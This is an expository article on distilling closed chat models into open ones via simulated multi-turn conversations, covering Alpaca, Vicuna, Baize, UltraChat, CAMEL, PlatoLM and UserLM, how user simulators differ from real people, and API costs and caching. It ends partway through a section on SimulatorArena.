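# Training open chat models on simulated conversations with closed ones: gains in quality, transfer of safety behaviour, and terms of use

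## Why open models are trained on conversations with closed ones

An open model is a language model whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, anyone can download. A closed model runs only on its owner's computers, and outsiders use it through a website or a paid interface. Since early 2023, developers of open chat models have sent questions to closed models such as ChatGPT, collected the replies, and trained their own models to write similar ones. The closed model is the teacher and the open model is the student. To get whole conversations, developers often have another model play the human user.

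### Base models and chat models

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. In pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, it does this over an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical use, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Given a question, a base model may well continue with five more, since lists of questions are common on the web.

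Post-training is further training on smaller, selected datasets. It turns the base model into a chat model, which treats incoming text as a message and replies to it. Van Duijn and colleagues estimate that pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning for a new task typically takes minutes to hours. A small laboratory that can download someone else's base model therefore needs little computing power to turn it into a chat model, but it does need good examples of chat.

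### What paid access shows and hides

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends text to the server, which returns text.

At every step, a model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary and then picks one. These probabilities are very useful to anyone who wants to copy the model. Some APIs have returned part of this list as "logprobs" (log probabilities), but OpenAI's leading models no longer do. The documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for programmers who call commercial models, lists logprobs among the options that GPT-6 and later models do not support. Users had already met the restriction in the GPT-5 series. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

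Reasoning models also write out step-by-step working before they answer, but customers cannot read it. OpenAI's API guide explains that customers pay for these hidden reasoning tokens at the output rate. The API can supply a readable summary of the reasoning on request. It can also return the reasoning text as an encrypted block, which the customer's program can send back with the next request but cannot decipher. A paying customer can therefore collect only the final answer and sometimes a summary of the reasoning.

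### Distillation from probabilities and from text

The most direct way to use such answers is supervised fine-tuning. A developer gathers prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the answer more probable, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. People can write the answers, but when a stronger model writes them, the procedure is a form of distillation. That term originally meant training one model to match another's output probabilities, which carry more information than its final answers alone.

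Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it for training a small network to match the output probabilities of a large one. They reasoned that a classifier's wrong answers carry information. A network that sees a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, yet one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and these ratios reveal how the network generalises. Because such small numbers barely affect ordinary training, Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a temperature $T$:

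$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $q_i$ is the resulting probability. Setting $T = 1$ gives the usual output. A class with a millionth of the top class's probability at $T = 1$ has about half the top class's probability at $T = 20$, which is large enough for the student to learn from.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained without any regularisation, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, its errors fell to 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about the digit from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

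A customer of a closed chat model cannot do this. The available method goes back to machine translation, where Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher, ran it over the training sentences, and trained a student on the translations that came out. A little algebra shows how this relates to the original idea. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the tokens of the answer, $q$ the teacher's distribution and $p_\theta$ the student's. With full access, the student minimises

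$$-\sum_t \sum_k q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $k$ runs over the whole vocabulary. A developer who sees only the token $y_t$ that the teacher produced has to replace $q$ with a distribution that puts 1 on that token and 0 on all others. The inner sum then shrinks to a single term:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Text-only distillation uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers as the examples, so it needs no special training setup. The student and teacher can also divide text into different tokens, which they could not do if training compared their probabilities.

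A student trained on the teacher's text loses less than one might expect, at least in translation. In Kim and Rush's experiments, training on the text worked better than matching the teacher's word-by-word probabilities for English to German, and about equally well for Thai to English. A student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000. Kim and Rush also point out that teacher text sampled at random gives an estimate of the full sequence-level objective. Text is thus a sparser signal than probabilities, but not a misleading one. Each answer shows one path the teacher might have taken, and a developer who wants to know how likely the alternatives were must pay for more answers. These results may not carry over fully to chat, because Kim and Rush owned their teacher and could search for its highest-scoring translation, and because a sentence has far fewer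 acceptable translations than an open question has acceptable answers. Text also mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing and tone, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes, and a student trained on it learns both.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses the standard approach for closed teacher models, and *SODA* (2026) says that models such as GPT-5 and Claude in practice give access only to text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three competitors of abusing distillation but calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", which laboratories routinely apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

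### Why whole conversations are scarce

Many conversations run over several turns, each consisting of a user message and the assistant's reply. A chat model therefore needs multi-turn coherence, which means that each reply is consistent with what earlier turns established.

Suppose a user asks for a dinner menu for six and mentions that one guest has a nut allergy. The assistant suggests soup and roast salmon. The user then asks how long the salmon needs in the oven, and the assistant gives a time. Next, the user asks for a dessert that will keep overnight. If the assistant offers a recipe for almond tart, it has failed to account for the allergy, which the user mentioned only in the first message.

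A grader who read only the third message would give the almond tart full marks. Similarly, a training set of single exchanges contains no case in which the right answer depends on an earlier turn. A student model trained on single exchanges may still handle such cases, because its base model has already learned from long documents in which later sentences depend on earlier ones. The benefit of multi-turn examples therefore needs to be measured.

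In 2023 few multi-turn conversations between people and chatbots were public. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, compared eight datasets, including their own, and five had only one turn per dialogue. Of the other three, one was mostly banter and two used questions from simulated users. One reason for the shortage is the work involved. Somebody has to take the user's role, read each reply and think of a sensible next message, and Ding and colleagues describe even the collection of human-written instructions and answers as slow and labour-intensive. Privacy is another reason. Kong, Fan and colleagues (2023) observe in *PlatoLM* that people tell chatbots things they would not want to see in a public dataset.

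The shortage has eased since then. Van Duijn and colleagues cite WildChat, a 2024 collection of more than a million real interactions with ChatGPT. But a fixed collection contains only answers from the models in use when it was gathered, on the subjects their users raised. A developer who wants answers from a newer teacher model, or five thousand conversations about tax law, still has to generate them.

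### From Alpaca to simulated users

The first attempts came within a few months in 2023, after Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models, to researchers. Later models have long since surpassed the ones used.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from 175 instructions with answers that people had written. The team showed samples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it write more, until they had 52,000 instructions, each with one answer. The data cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on it took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the resulting model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. However, the five student authors judged the answers themselves and tested only single-turn instructions. Alpaca also stated falsehoods more often than text-davinci-003 did; for example, it named Dar es Salaam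 as the capital of Tanzania. The team restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models.

Alpaca's training data contained no conversations. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) was trained on about 70,000 from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, so real people had written the user's side. To adapt Alpaca's training code to longer conversations, the team raised the maximum length from 512 to 2,048 tokens and cut conversations that exceeded it into segments. It also computed the loss only on the chatbot's replies, so that the model learned to answer users rather than imitate them.

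LMSYS considered the questions in Alpaca's test too easy to distinguish between good chatbots, so it had GPT-4 write 80 harder ones and grade the answers. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to Alpaca on more than 90% of them. The team called this evaluation "non-scientific", and Kong and colleagues class the 80 questions as a single-round benchmark. Vicuna's early fame is therefore weak evidence that conversational data makes a model better at conversation. The training data also contained many short conversations. Kong and colleagues found that just over half of the ShareGPT conversations with ten rounds or fewer ended by the second round.

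Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Baize*. They granted that ShareGPT's quality was high, since people tend to share conversations that pleased them. But they warned that the posts might contain very sensitive personal information, and that users might own the copyright in what they had typed, and possibly in the replies too. The objection is fair, because someone who posts a chat for friends to read has not agreed to its use as training data. However, Xu and colleagues were also recommending their own alternative, and their claim that it avoids third-party copyright problems holds only if the questions that start the conversations carry a suitable licence. The claim also doesn't address what the teacher model's owner may object to.

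Some researchers replaced the human user with a model. In Baize, ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversation. Ding and colleagues had two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, and Kong and colleagues trained a separate model to ask questions the way ShareGPT's users did.

To train an open model this way, a developer first needs a model that can play the user, opening a conversation and keeping it going believably. The closed model acts as the teacher and answers each message, and the developer stores its replies. The developer then trains the student model on the stored transcripts and decides what to release and under which conditions. Early developers made different choices about release. Stanford published Alpaca's data at once but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance, whereas LMSYS published Vicuna's weights but not the conversations.

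## Prompting a commercial model to play the user

The simplest user simulator is an ordinary chat model told to act as a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes this kind of role-play as the dominant simulator for training assistants, and notes that its most common form needs no human data. A developer can ask the model for a whole conversation in one request, as was done for Baize's dataset (2023), or run two copies of it and pass messages between them, as was done for UltraChat (2023).

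### One request for a whole conversation

Xu and colleagues call their method self-chat because one model, gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote both sides of each conversation. Each one started from a seed, a question or phrase that sets the topic. They took about 55,000 seed questions from Quora, a general question-and-answer site, and about as many from Stack Overflow, a similar site for programmers.

A program inserted each seed into a fixed template. The template described a conversation between a human and an AI assistant about the seed, and specified a label to start each message. The human was to ask related questions and stop when none were left, while the assistant was to try not to ask any. The template ended with a greeting from each side, and the model continued the transcript until the conversation reached a natural end.

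One seed asked how to fix a Google Play Store account that isn't working. The simulated user turned this into a first message, and the assistant suggested checking the internet connection, clearing the app's cache and data, and reinstalling the app. The user then asked how to clear the cache, whether that would delete anything, and what to do if it didn't help. The final answer was to reinstall the app, as the first reply had suggested. A person could well ask these questions, but the user is only working through the list in the first reply and never mentions an error message, a type of phone or a fix that has already failed.

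The team collected 111,500 such conversations, averaging just under four turns, for about $100. They used the same method with seed questions from MedQuAD, a medical dataset, to produce another 47,000 conversations for a healthcare version of Baize.

However, the replies seemed shorter than those ChatGPT gave when it answered one message at a time. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues therefore had a second copy of ChatGPT write each reply separately and replaced the originals with these. The average length of a reply roughly quadrupled for Quora seeds and doubled for Stack Overflow seeds. The paper does not mention rewriting the user's questions to match. If the team did not change them, some follow-up questions may ask for details that the longer reply had already given.

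### Two copies taking turns

Ding and colleagues built UltraChat with two copies of ChatGPT from the start. They argued that a transcript written in one go misses the benefit of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. This is plausible, since that training shaped ChatGPT's answers to users, and a script of a whole conversation is a different kind of text from an answer.

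They illustrate the difference with two conversations that open with the same question about the benefits and risks of coffee. In the transcript generated with a single request, the assistant answers in one short paragraph, and the user asks how much coffee counts as moderate. In the UltraChat version, the assistant lists five benefits, five risks and seven tips, and the user replies that morning coffee sometimes makes them jittery. The second user sounds more like a person with a reason for asking. Some of the assistant's longer reply is padding, though, such as the tip to buy organic coffee. A single pair of examples also can't show which method is better.

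Each UltraChat conversation starts from a prepared opening line. One copy of ChatGPT answers it, and a second copy, instructed to act as the user, reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. The two alternate for three to seven rounds. Because the opening line fixes the topic, Ding and colleagues put most of their effort into producing varied openings, which they divided into three sectors.

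The first sector, questions about the world, drew on two sources:

- **Topics.** ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, such as technology, travel, and food and drink, and then 30 to 50 subtopics for each. It wrote ten questions per subtopic and ten more based on each of those. Thirty topics can thus yield between 99,000 and 165,000 questions.
- **Entities.** The team took the 10,000 entries in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things, that occur most often in Wikipedia articles. For each entity it generated five general questions, ten more specific ones and 20 that moved on to related subjects.

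After filtering and sampling, about 500,000 questions remained as opening lines.

The second sector covers writing. The team chose 20 kinds of text, including emails, poems, legal documents and computer programs, and had ChatGPT write instructions for producing each kind. The team then had ChatGPT make about 80% of the instructions more detailed.

For the third sector, work on existing material, the team took 100,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, and sorted them into the same 20 kinds by keywords in their web addresses. ChatGPT wrote five instructions for each passage, for example to summarise or translate it, and a template joined each instruction to its passage. This gave another 500,000 opening lines.

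The finished dataset contains 1,468,352 conversations, with an average of 3.8 turns and 1,467 tokens. Ding and colleagues measured Baize's conversations at an average of 3.1 turns and 294 tokens. Two copies therefore produced much longer conversations than one, but when the researchers had ChatGPT score samples of both datasets for coherence from one to ten, both averaged 9.06.

In *CAMEL*, published the same year, Li, Hammoud and colleagues gave two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo an occupation each and a shared task. In their main example, the user is a stock trader who directs the assistant, a Python programmer, in building a program that trades based on the mood of social media posts. The user gives one instruction at a time, and the assistant must answer each with a specific solution. Using fifty roles for each side and ten tasks for every pair of roles, they generated 25,000 conversations.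 The fixed format makes it easy to extract instructions and solutions for training, but few real users plan a project and then dictate it step by step.

### What the extra requests cost

At first, Xu and colleagues generated each transcript all at once, because generating one turn at a time costs more. With every new message, the customer has to resend the earlier conversation and pay for the model to read it again.

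Suppose a conversation has $T$ turns, with user messages of $u$ tokens and replies of $r$ tokens. Before writing reply number $t$, the teacher reads $t-1$ complete turns and one new message. Over the whole conversation it reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u+(t-1)(u+r)\bigr] \;=\; Tu+(u+r)\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens and writes $Tr$. The number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of turns. For this reason Li and colleagues stopped every CAMEL conversation at 40 messages, which is 20 turns.

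If the messages in a conversation of that length have 100 tokens each and the replies 900, the teacher reads $2{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times 190 = 192{,}000$ tokens and writes 18,000. In a single self-chat request, it would read only a short template but write all 20,000 tokens, including the user's. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026 as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, the turn-by-turn conversation costs $1.13 and the single request $0.40.

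Prompt caching removes most of the difference. The provider keeps the processed conversation for a few minutes and charges much less to read it again. For Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and each rereading costs $0.20 per million. Every request after the first adds only the last reply and the new message, so the developer pays the storage price for 19,100 tokens and the rereading price for the other 172,900. The total input cost falls from $0.77 to $0.13.

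| Method, for 20 turns | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript in one request | about 150 | 20,000 | $0.40 |
| Turn by turn, no caching | 192,000 | 18,000 | $1.13 |
| Turn by turn, with caching | 192,000 | 18,000 | $0.49 |

These calculations leave out hidden reasoning and assume that the provider caches even the short prompts of the first few turns. They also favour the single request by assuming that it produces full-length replies, which it did not in Baize.

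The model playing the user also has to read the conversation. If the first message comes from a prepared list, this model reads a total of 190,000 tokens, plus its instructions, to write the other 19 user messages. That would cost about $0.80 with Opus 5.5 and no caching, but two cents with Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model priced at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. A developer who wants only the teacher's replies can therefore save a good deal by using a cheaper model to play the user.

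Anthropic also halves its prices for batched requests that don't need an immediate reply. This suits self-chat, where each conversation is one independent request. A developer who generates conversations turn by turn has to wait for each batch of replies before preparing the next batch of questions, so 20 turns would take 20 batches of teacher replies.

For short conversations, the choice of method has little effect on cost. A conversation close to UltraChat's average might have four turns, with messages of 40 tokens and replies of 330. The teacher reads 2,380 tokens and writes 1,320, which costs 3.6 cents with Opus 5.5 even without caching, compared with 3.0 cents for writing the whole conversation in a single request. The teacher's side of 1.47 million such conversations would cost about $53,000 with Opus 5.5 and $1,300 with Haiku 5.5.

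### Slipping into the assistant's role

A chat model trained to write the assistant's turns tends to keep doing so when a developer asks it to write the user's. Ding and colleagues found that a simulator given only the conversation so far often began to act as an assistant, which they call "role confounding", and the conversation lost coherence. After a reply about coffee and sleep, for instance, the simulator might offer more tips on sleeping well instead of asking a question. To prevent this, they instructed the simulator to adopt various user personalities. In the writing sector, they also kept reminding it that the aim was to produce and refine a piece of text.

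Li and colleagues also found that the assistant sometimes began giving instructions and the user carried them out. Their prompts told both copies of the model never to flip roles, and a program ended the conversation if the assistant issued an instruction or if the user gave none for three rounds. In other conversations the roles stayed the same, but the exchange failed because the assistant repeated the instruction back or promised to do something and never did it.

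Prompts have become more elaborate since then. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who are deluded or distressed, limits its simulator to two to four short sentences per message. The simulator must not comment on the simulation and should reveal personal details gradually. It must also end every sentence with a punctuation mark, which many real users often leave out.

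A simulator that stays in its role may still write like an assistant. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) summarises research in which simulators wrote long, polite messages full of explanation, even when told to speak as someone else. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) adds that simulators use a limited range of words and ideas, tend to agree, and lose their personas over several turns. It attributes these faults to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. If that is right, better prompts can only partly correct them, which is one reason some researchers train a separate model on real users' messages.

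### Manners, confusion and changes of mind

Two polite models may have trouble ending a conversation. Li and colleagues saw pairs thank each other or say goodbye indefinitely, in some cases while apparently recognising that they were stuck. The researchers gave the model playing the user a fixed phrase for declaring the task finished, and the program stopped when that phrase appeared. For UltraChat, Ding and colleagues removed phrases such as "Thank you" and "Thanks" from the finished transcripts, along with the "You're welcome" that followed. This filtering makes the simulated user sound less artificial, but it does not add the impatience or vagueness of real users.

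How far simulators differ from people is now a matter of measurement. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves the customers of a fictional shop and airline. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The simulators included GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

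| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When playing the user, GPT-4o appeared to get confused and to change its mind about twice as often as people did. It hedged about wanting to return an item even though its instructions were clear. When people ran into trouble, they sometimes complained that the situation was ridiculous, whereas simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else. Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers immediately, while a person might just ask for help with a return.

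Zhou and colleagues combined such behaviour with other measures, including how often the agent succeeded, into a score out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, so most general-purpose simulators made its work easier. The comparison is limited because the people were also playing a part, from written instructions, and the researchers detected politeness and uncertainty by matching words. But the method is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as 1% against 29%.

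These results come from tests of agents, but they matter for training data too. If simulated users state everything clearly at the start, the teacher will rarely have to ask what someone means, correct a misunderstanding or calm an angry customer, so the student will have few examples of those replies to learn from.

A prompt that describes human habits may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote one for GPT-5-mini from their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features became more human-like, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They regard this as a small first experiment, so a better prompt might still work.

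### The influence of the seed

Simulated conversations also depend heavily on their seeds. When the seeds are Quora questions, the conversations cover what people ask on Quora, and the simulator seldom introduces other topics. Ding and colleagues were not surprised that their student model did poorly at mathematics, because they had not deliberately included mathematical problems among UltraChat's opening lines.

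Their seeds caused a different problem in the third sector, work on existing material, where the simulated user often asked for information that the passage did not contain. Annotators scored each reply in 500 conversations 0, 0.5 or 1 for helpfulness. The average was 0.893 in this sector, compared with 0.971 for questions about the world and 0.978 for writing. The teacher was usually right to reply that it could not answer, but the student is then trained on many exchanges in which the user gets no answer.

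In the same check, conversations scored lower for coherence in the second and third sectors, where the simulator received more guidance, at 0.982 and 0.964 against 0.996 in the first. Ding and colleagues see a trade-off between control and naturalness. The evidence for it is thin, since the differences are small, the sectors also involve different tasks, and the two annotators of each conversation agreed only moderately.

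One remedy is to start with a real user's message. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* includes a simulator that takes its first message from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This gives a realistic spread of topics and first phrasings, although a model playing the user still writes the later messages. Another version adds a randomly chosen description of the user, such as someone impatient who expects quick answers.

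### Conversations with a checkable result

A customer service conversation can be judged more objectively than a casual chat, by checking whether the database contains the right booking at the end. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this check to generate training conversations in which the assistant also operates software tools. The Salesforce team used the shop and airline settings from τ-bench, which together have 15 tools for looking things up and 13 for changing records.

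They began with a blueprint for each conversation. It contained the user's request, the tool calls that would fulfil it and the information the user should receive. To find plausible combinations of tools, a program followed a map of which tool's output could serve as another's input. A model then wrote the request, with a description of the customer to add variety. Every blueprint had to pass several checks:

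1. A program ran the tool calls to make sure that they worked.
2. Automated tests compared them with company rules, such as limits on what a customer may cancel.
3. Several models judged whether the calls really did what the user had asked for, and decided by majority vote.

If a blueprint failed, the generator received a summary of the faults and tried again. This feedback raised the share of successful blueprints from 28% to 70%. The team also built harder tasks by joining simple ones that had already passed and belonged to the same customer. Each combined task needed a new request and further checks.

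The conversation began only after this. The simulated user knew the request but not the tools, and revealed the details gradually. The teacher, gpt-4o, replied to the user and called the tools. The team used both gpt-4o and DeepSeek V3, an open model, across the stages of generating tasks, checking them and simulating conversations. They allowed up to three attempts per task and kept a conversation only if the final state of the database and the agent's answers matched the blueprint. About two thirds of the simulations succeeded. The conversations averaged six user messages and seven tool calls, and the team released 5,000 of them.

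Prabhakar and colleagues found that over several turns the simulated user could drift from its instructions or be misled by the agent's replies. To counter this, they generated four candidate messages at each turn and had the model criticise them and pick the best. They tested this method on τ-bench's retail tasks, running each set five times with gpt-4o as the agent. The average success rate rose from 62.8% to 67.0%, and the variance between runs fell from 11.1 to 2.6.

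The lower variance indicates a steadier simulator. The higher success rate is harder to interpret, because people in Zhou and colleagues' study were more difficult to serve than most simulators. A simulator that never strays from the request is easier to serve but may also be less like a person.

Checking the result guarantees that the recorded actions were correct, whatever the user sounded like. It also means the dataset contains only successes. Prabhakar and colleagues propose using the rejected conversations in later work, as examples to contrast with the good ones during training.

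## Training a model to behave like a real user

A transcript of a person talking to ChatGPT can train two different models. A developer who wants a chat model trains it to predict the replies and uses the person's messages only as context. If the developer reverses the roles, the same transcript trains a user simulator, which predicts what the person will type next. Suppose a conversation consists of user messages $u_1, \dots, u_T$ and replies $a_1, \dots, a_T$. Training a chat model minimises

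$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid u_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, u_t)$$

and training a user simulator minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(u_t \mid u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Both are ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the first user message has nothing before it, so a simulator has to learn to open a conversation as well as continue one.

### Socratic, the simulator behind PlatoLM

In 2023, Kong and colleagues used this reversal to build a simulator called Socratic. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 20,000 ShareGPT conversations, training it to predict only the users' messages. They then had Socratic converse with GPT-3.5-turbo and trained the student model, PlatoLM, on the transcripts.

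Exact duplicates affected just over half of the raw ShareGPT collection. Socratic tended to repeat questions from the duplicated conversations, so the team removed the extra copies. In about 8% of conversations, the user asked the same question more than once, often because ChatGPT had not answered it properly. The team kept these repeats; removing them made the results worse.

LLaMA could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Kong and colleagues split longer conversations into segments. Each segment ended with one of ChatGPT's replies, and the next segment began with a copy of that reply. Otherwise, a segment might open with a request to "make it shorter" without the text that "it" referred to. Socratic also learned to start conversations from the segments that began with a user message, and to follow up from those that began with a reply.

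Socratic can work in two modes. In free mode, it generates the opening question, so the developer doesn't have to supply one. The developer can still steer it by naming a subject in the prompt. In seed mode, it continues from a first question and answer taken from another dataset.

In one free-mode conversation, Socratic's questions go from the best way to make money online, to how to do it without paying anything, to how to get rich without working hard. GPT-3.5-turbo's reply mentions luck, so the next question is how to get rich without working hard or being lucky. In another conversation, seeded with a question about which skis to buy, Socratic's messages include a height and weight and describe a beginner who prefers easy slopes. The simulated user in Baize's Google Play conversation volunteers no such details.

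Kong and colleagues ended each conversation when it passed 2,048 tokens. They considered having Socratic produce an end token to mark that the user had finished, but ShareGPT's users often changed the subject, which made it hard to tell the end of a conversation from the end of a topic. Many of their conversations were also very short, so a simulator that learned to stop when people did would usually stop after one or two rounds. The length limit avoids these problems but makes the conversations less realistic, since the simulated user keeps going even after its question has been answered.

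### What human-likeness scores measure

To compare Socratic with other sources of user messages, Kong and colleagues took 10,000 conversations from each and ran a detector of ChatGPT-written text on the questions. They also measured lexical diversity, which is higher when a text repeats fewer words, and had ChatGPT score the questions' complexity out of ten:

| Who wrote the user's messages | Human-likeness ratio | Turns | Lexical diversity | Complexity |
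|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users (ShareGPT) | 0.84 | 3.1 | 35.5 | 7.9 |
| Socratic, free mode | 0.67 | 5.4 | 31.6 | 8.6 |
| Socratic, ShareGPT seeds | 0.78 | 5.5 | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Prompted ChatGPT, ShareGPT seeds | 0.27 | 5.8 | 48.1 | 8.6 |
| ChatGPT (Baize) | 0.18 | 3.8 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| ChatGPT (UltraChat) | 0.12 | 3.8 | 76.5 | 8.4 |

The two rows with ShareGPT seeds give the fairest comparison because both simulators continued from the same opening exchanges. Socratic's ratio was 0.78 and prompted ChatGPT's was 0.27, so the difference comes from how each wrote its follow-up questions.

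The detector scores show that Socratic's messages lack many features of ChatGPT's prose, but not that a person would have written them. Even the real users scored only 0.84, either because the detector makes mistakes or because some of them had pasted in text from ChatGPT. The comparison may also favour Socratic, since a detector built to identify ChatGPT's output could miss artificial text from a LLaMA model. Because the detector measures only style, its scores do not show whether someone with a given goal would ask a particular question at that point, or whether the simulated users are as varied as real ones.

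The other measures are not much help in judging how lifelike simulated questions are. UltraChat's questions have twice the lexical diversity of real users' questions, so more variety does not necessarily make questions more human. ChatGPT gave real users the lowest marks of all the datasets for relevance and logic, so a developer who filtered simulated questions by such marks could remove the most lifelike ones.

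Kong and colleagues nevertheless found that student models tended to be better when their training data was more human-like. Human-likeness had a correlation of 0.75 with the students' scores on first-turn questions and 0.85 with their scores on second-turn questions. This is suggestive, but they compared only a handful of datasets, which also differed in length and subject matter.

### Giving the simulated user a goal

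Free mode produces plausible users, but a developer cannot easily make them pursue a particular task. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Flipping the Dialogue* with a family of simulators called UserLM. They removed near-duplicates from the real conversations in WildChat, which left 343,951 English conversations for training. None of the users in these conversations appeared in the test data.

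For each conversation, GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted, leaving out the details. Naous and colleagues call this summary the intent. A simulator is hard to direct without an intent, but if it receives every detail in advance, it merely repeats them. UserLM learned to predict the user's next message from the intent and the conversation so far, and to produce an end token after the last reply.

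The larger version of UserLM was trained from the Llama 3 8B base model. The team used perplexity to test how well it predicted messages from PRISM, a separate set of real conversations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a model with a perplexity of 7 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. UserLM scored 7.4, while the chat version of the same Llama model scored 36.3. Starting the training from a chat model also gave worse results than starting from a base model, which fits the view that training a model as an assistant makes it harder to train to behave like a user.

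In a test of role-keeping, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer would not supply it. Across 2,000 such questions, UserLM stayed in the user's role 94% of the time, compared with 39% for a prompted GPT-4o.

UserLM's end token also worked better than Kong and colleagues' concerns suggest. Its F1 score for predicting where real conversations ended was 63.5 out of 100, and no prompted model scored above 16. (F1 combines the share of real endings a model finds with the share of its predicted endings that are right.) Knowing the user's goal may make it easier to tell when the user has finished. A developer who wants long training conversations may still prefer a length limit, because many real users stop early.

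Naous and colleagues repeated the human-likeness test with a different detector, Pangram. Real users' messages scored an average of 90 out of 100, UserLM's about 80 and those of prompted models between 0 and 3. UserLM's messages scored this high even though they were entirely machine-written. The team points out that such tools mainly detect the style of AI assistants, so a high score means that a simulator does not write in that style.

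Predicting recorded messages also has a limitation, because a person could have continued the conversation in many other ways. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from their scores. A judge model with access to the user's history scored each simulated message on how hard it was to tell apart from the real user's. Human and automated ratings showed that this worked better than training on the recorded response, both in chatbot conversations and in Reddit discussions.

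### Whether simulators can stand in for people

A simulator can sound human and still lead a conversation to a different result than a real user would. In one of Naous and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o acted as the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. The team considers the lower score more realistic, which is plausible because UserLM gave information less evenly and phrased it less directly. But the comparison included no human users, and UserLM added demands that were not in the original task far more often than GPT-4o did (44% against 1%). An erratic simulator would also lower the assistant's score, so the drop alone does not show that UserLM is realistic.

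*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared simulated users directly with real ones. Paid participants answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot's help. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on some of these conversations to play the user, and tested it on questions it had not seen. They measured the correlation between the accuracy of simulated users and that of real users with the same chatbot. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the chatbot, and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama 3.1 8B. Before fine-tuning, the simulated users did too well because they did not reproduce people's mistakes. However, giving Llama the question with no user produced a correlation of 0.61, so the fine-tuned simulator added little for that chatbot.

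Better prompts can also help a model behave like a real user. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers used nine chat models to get help with a maths problem or write a document, then rated the assistant. The researchers had GPT-4o play the same users, with and without a profile of each person's knowledge, preferences and writing habits. A separate model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

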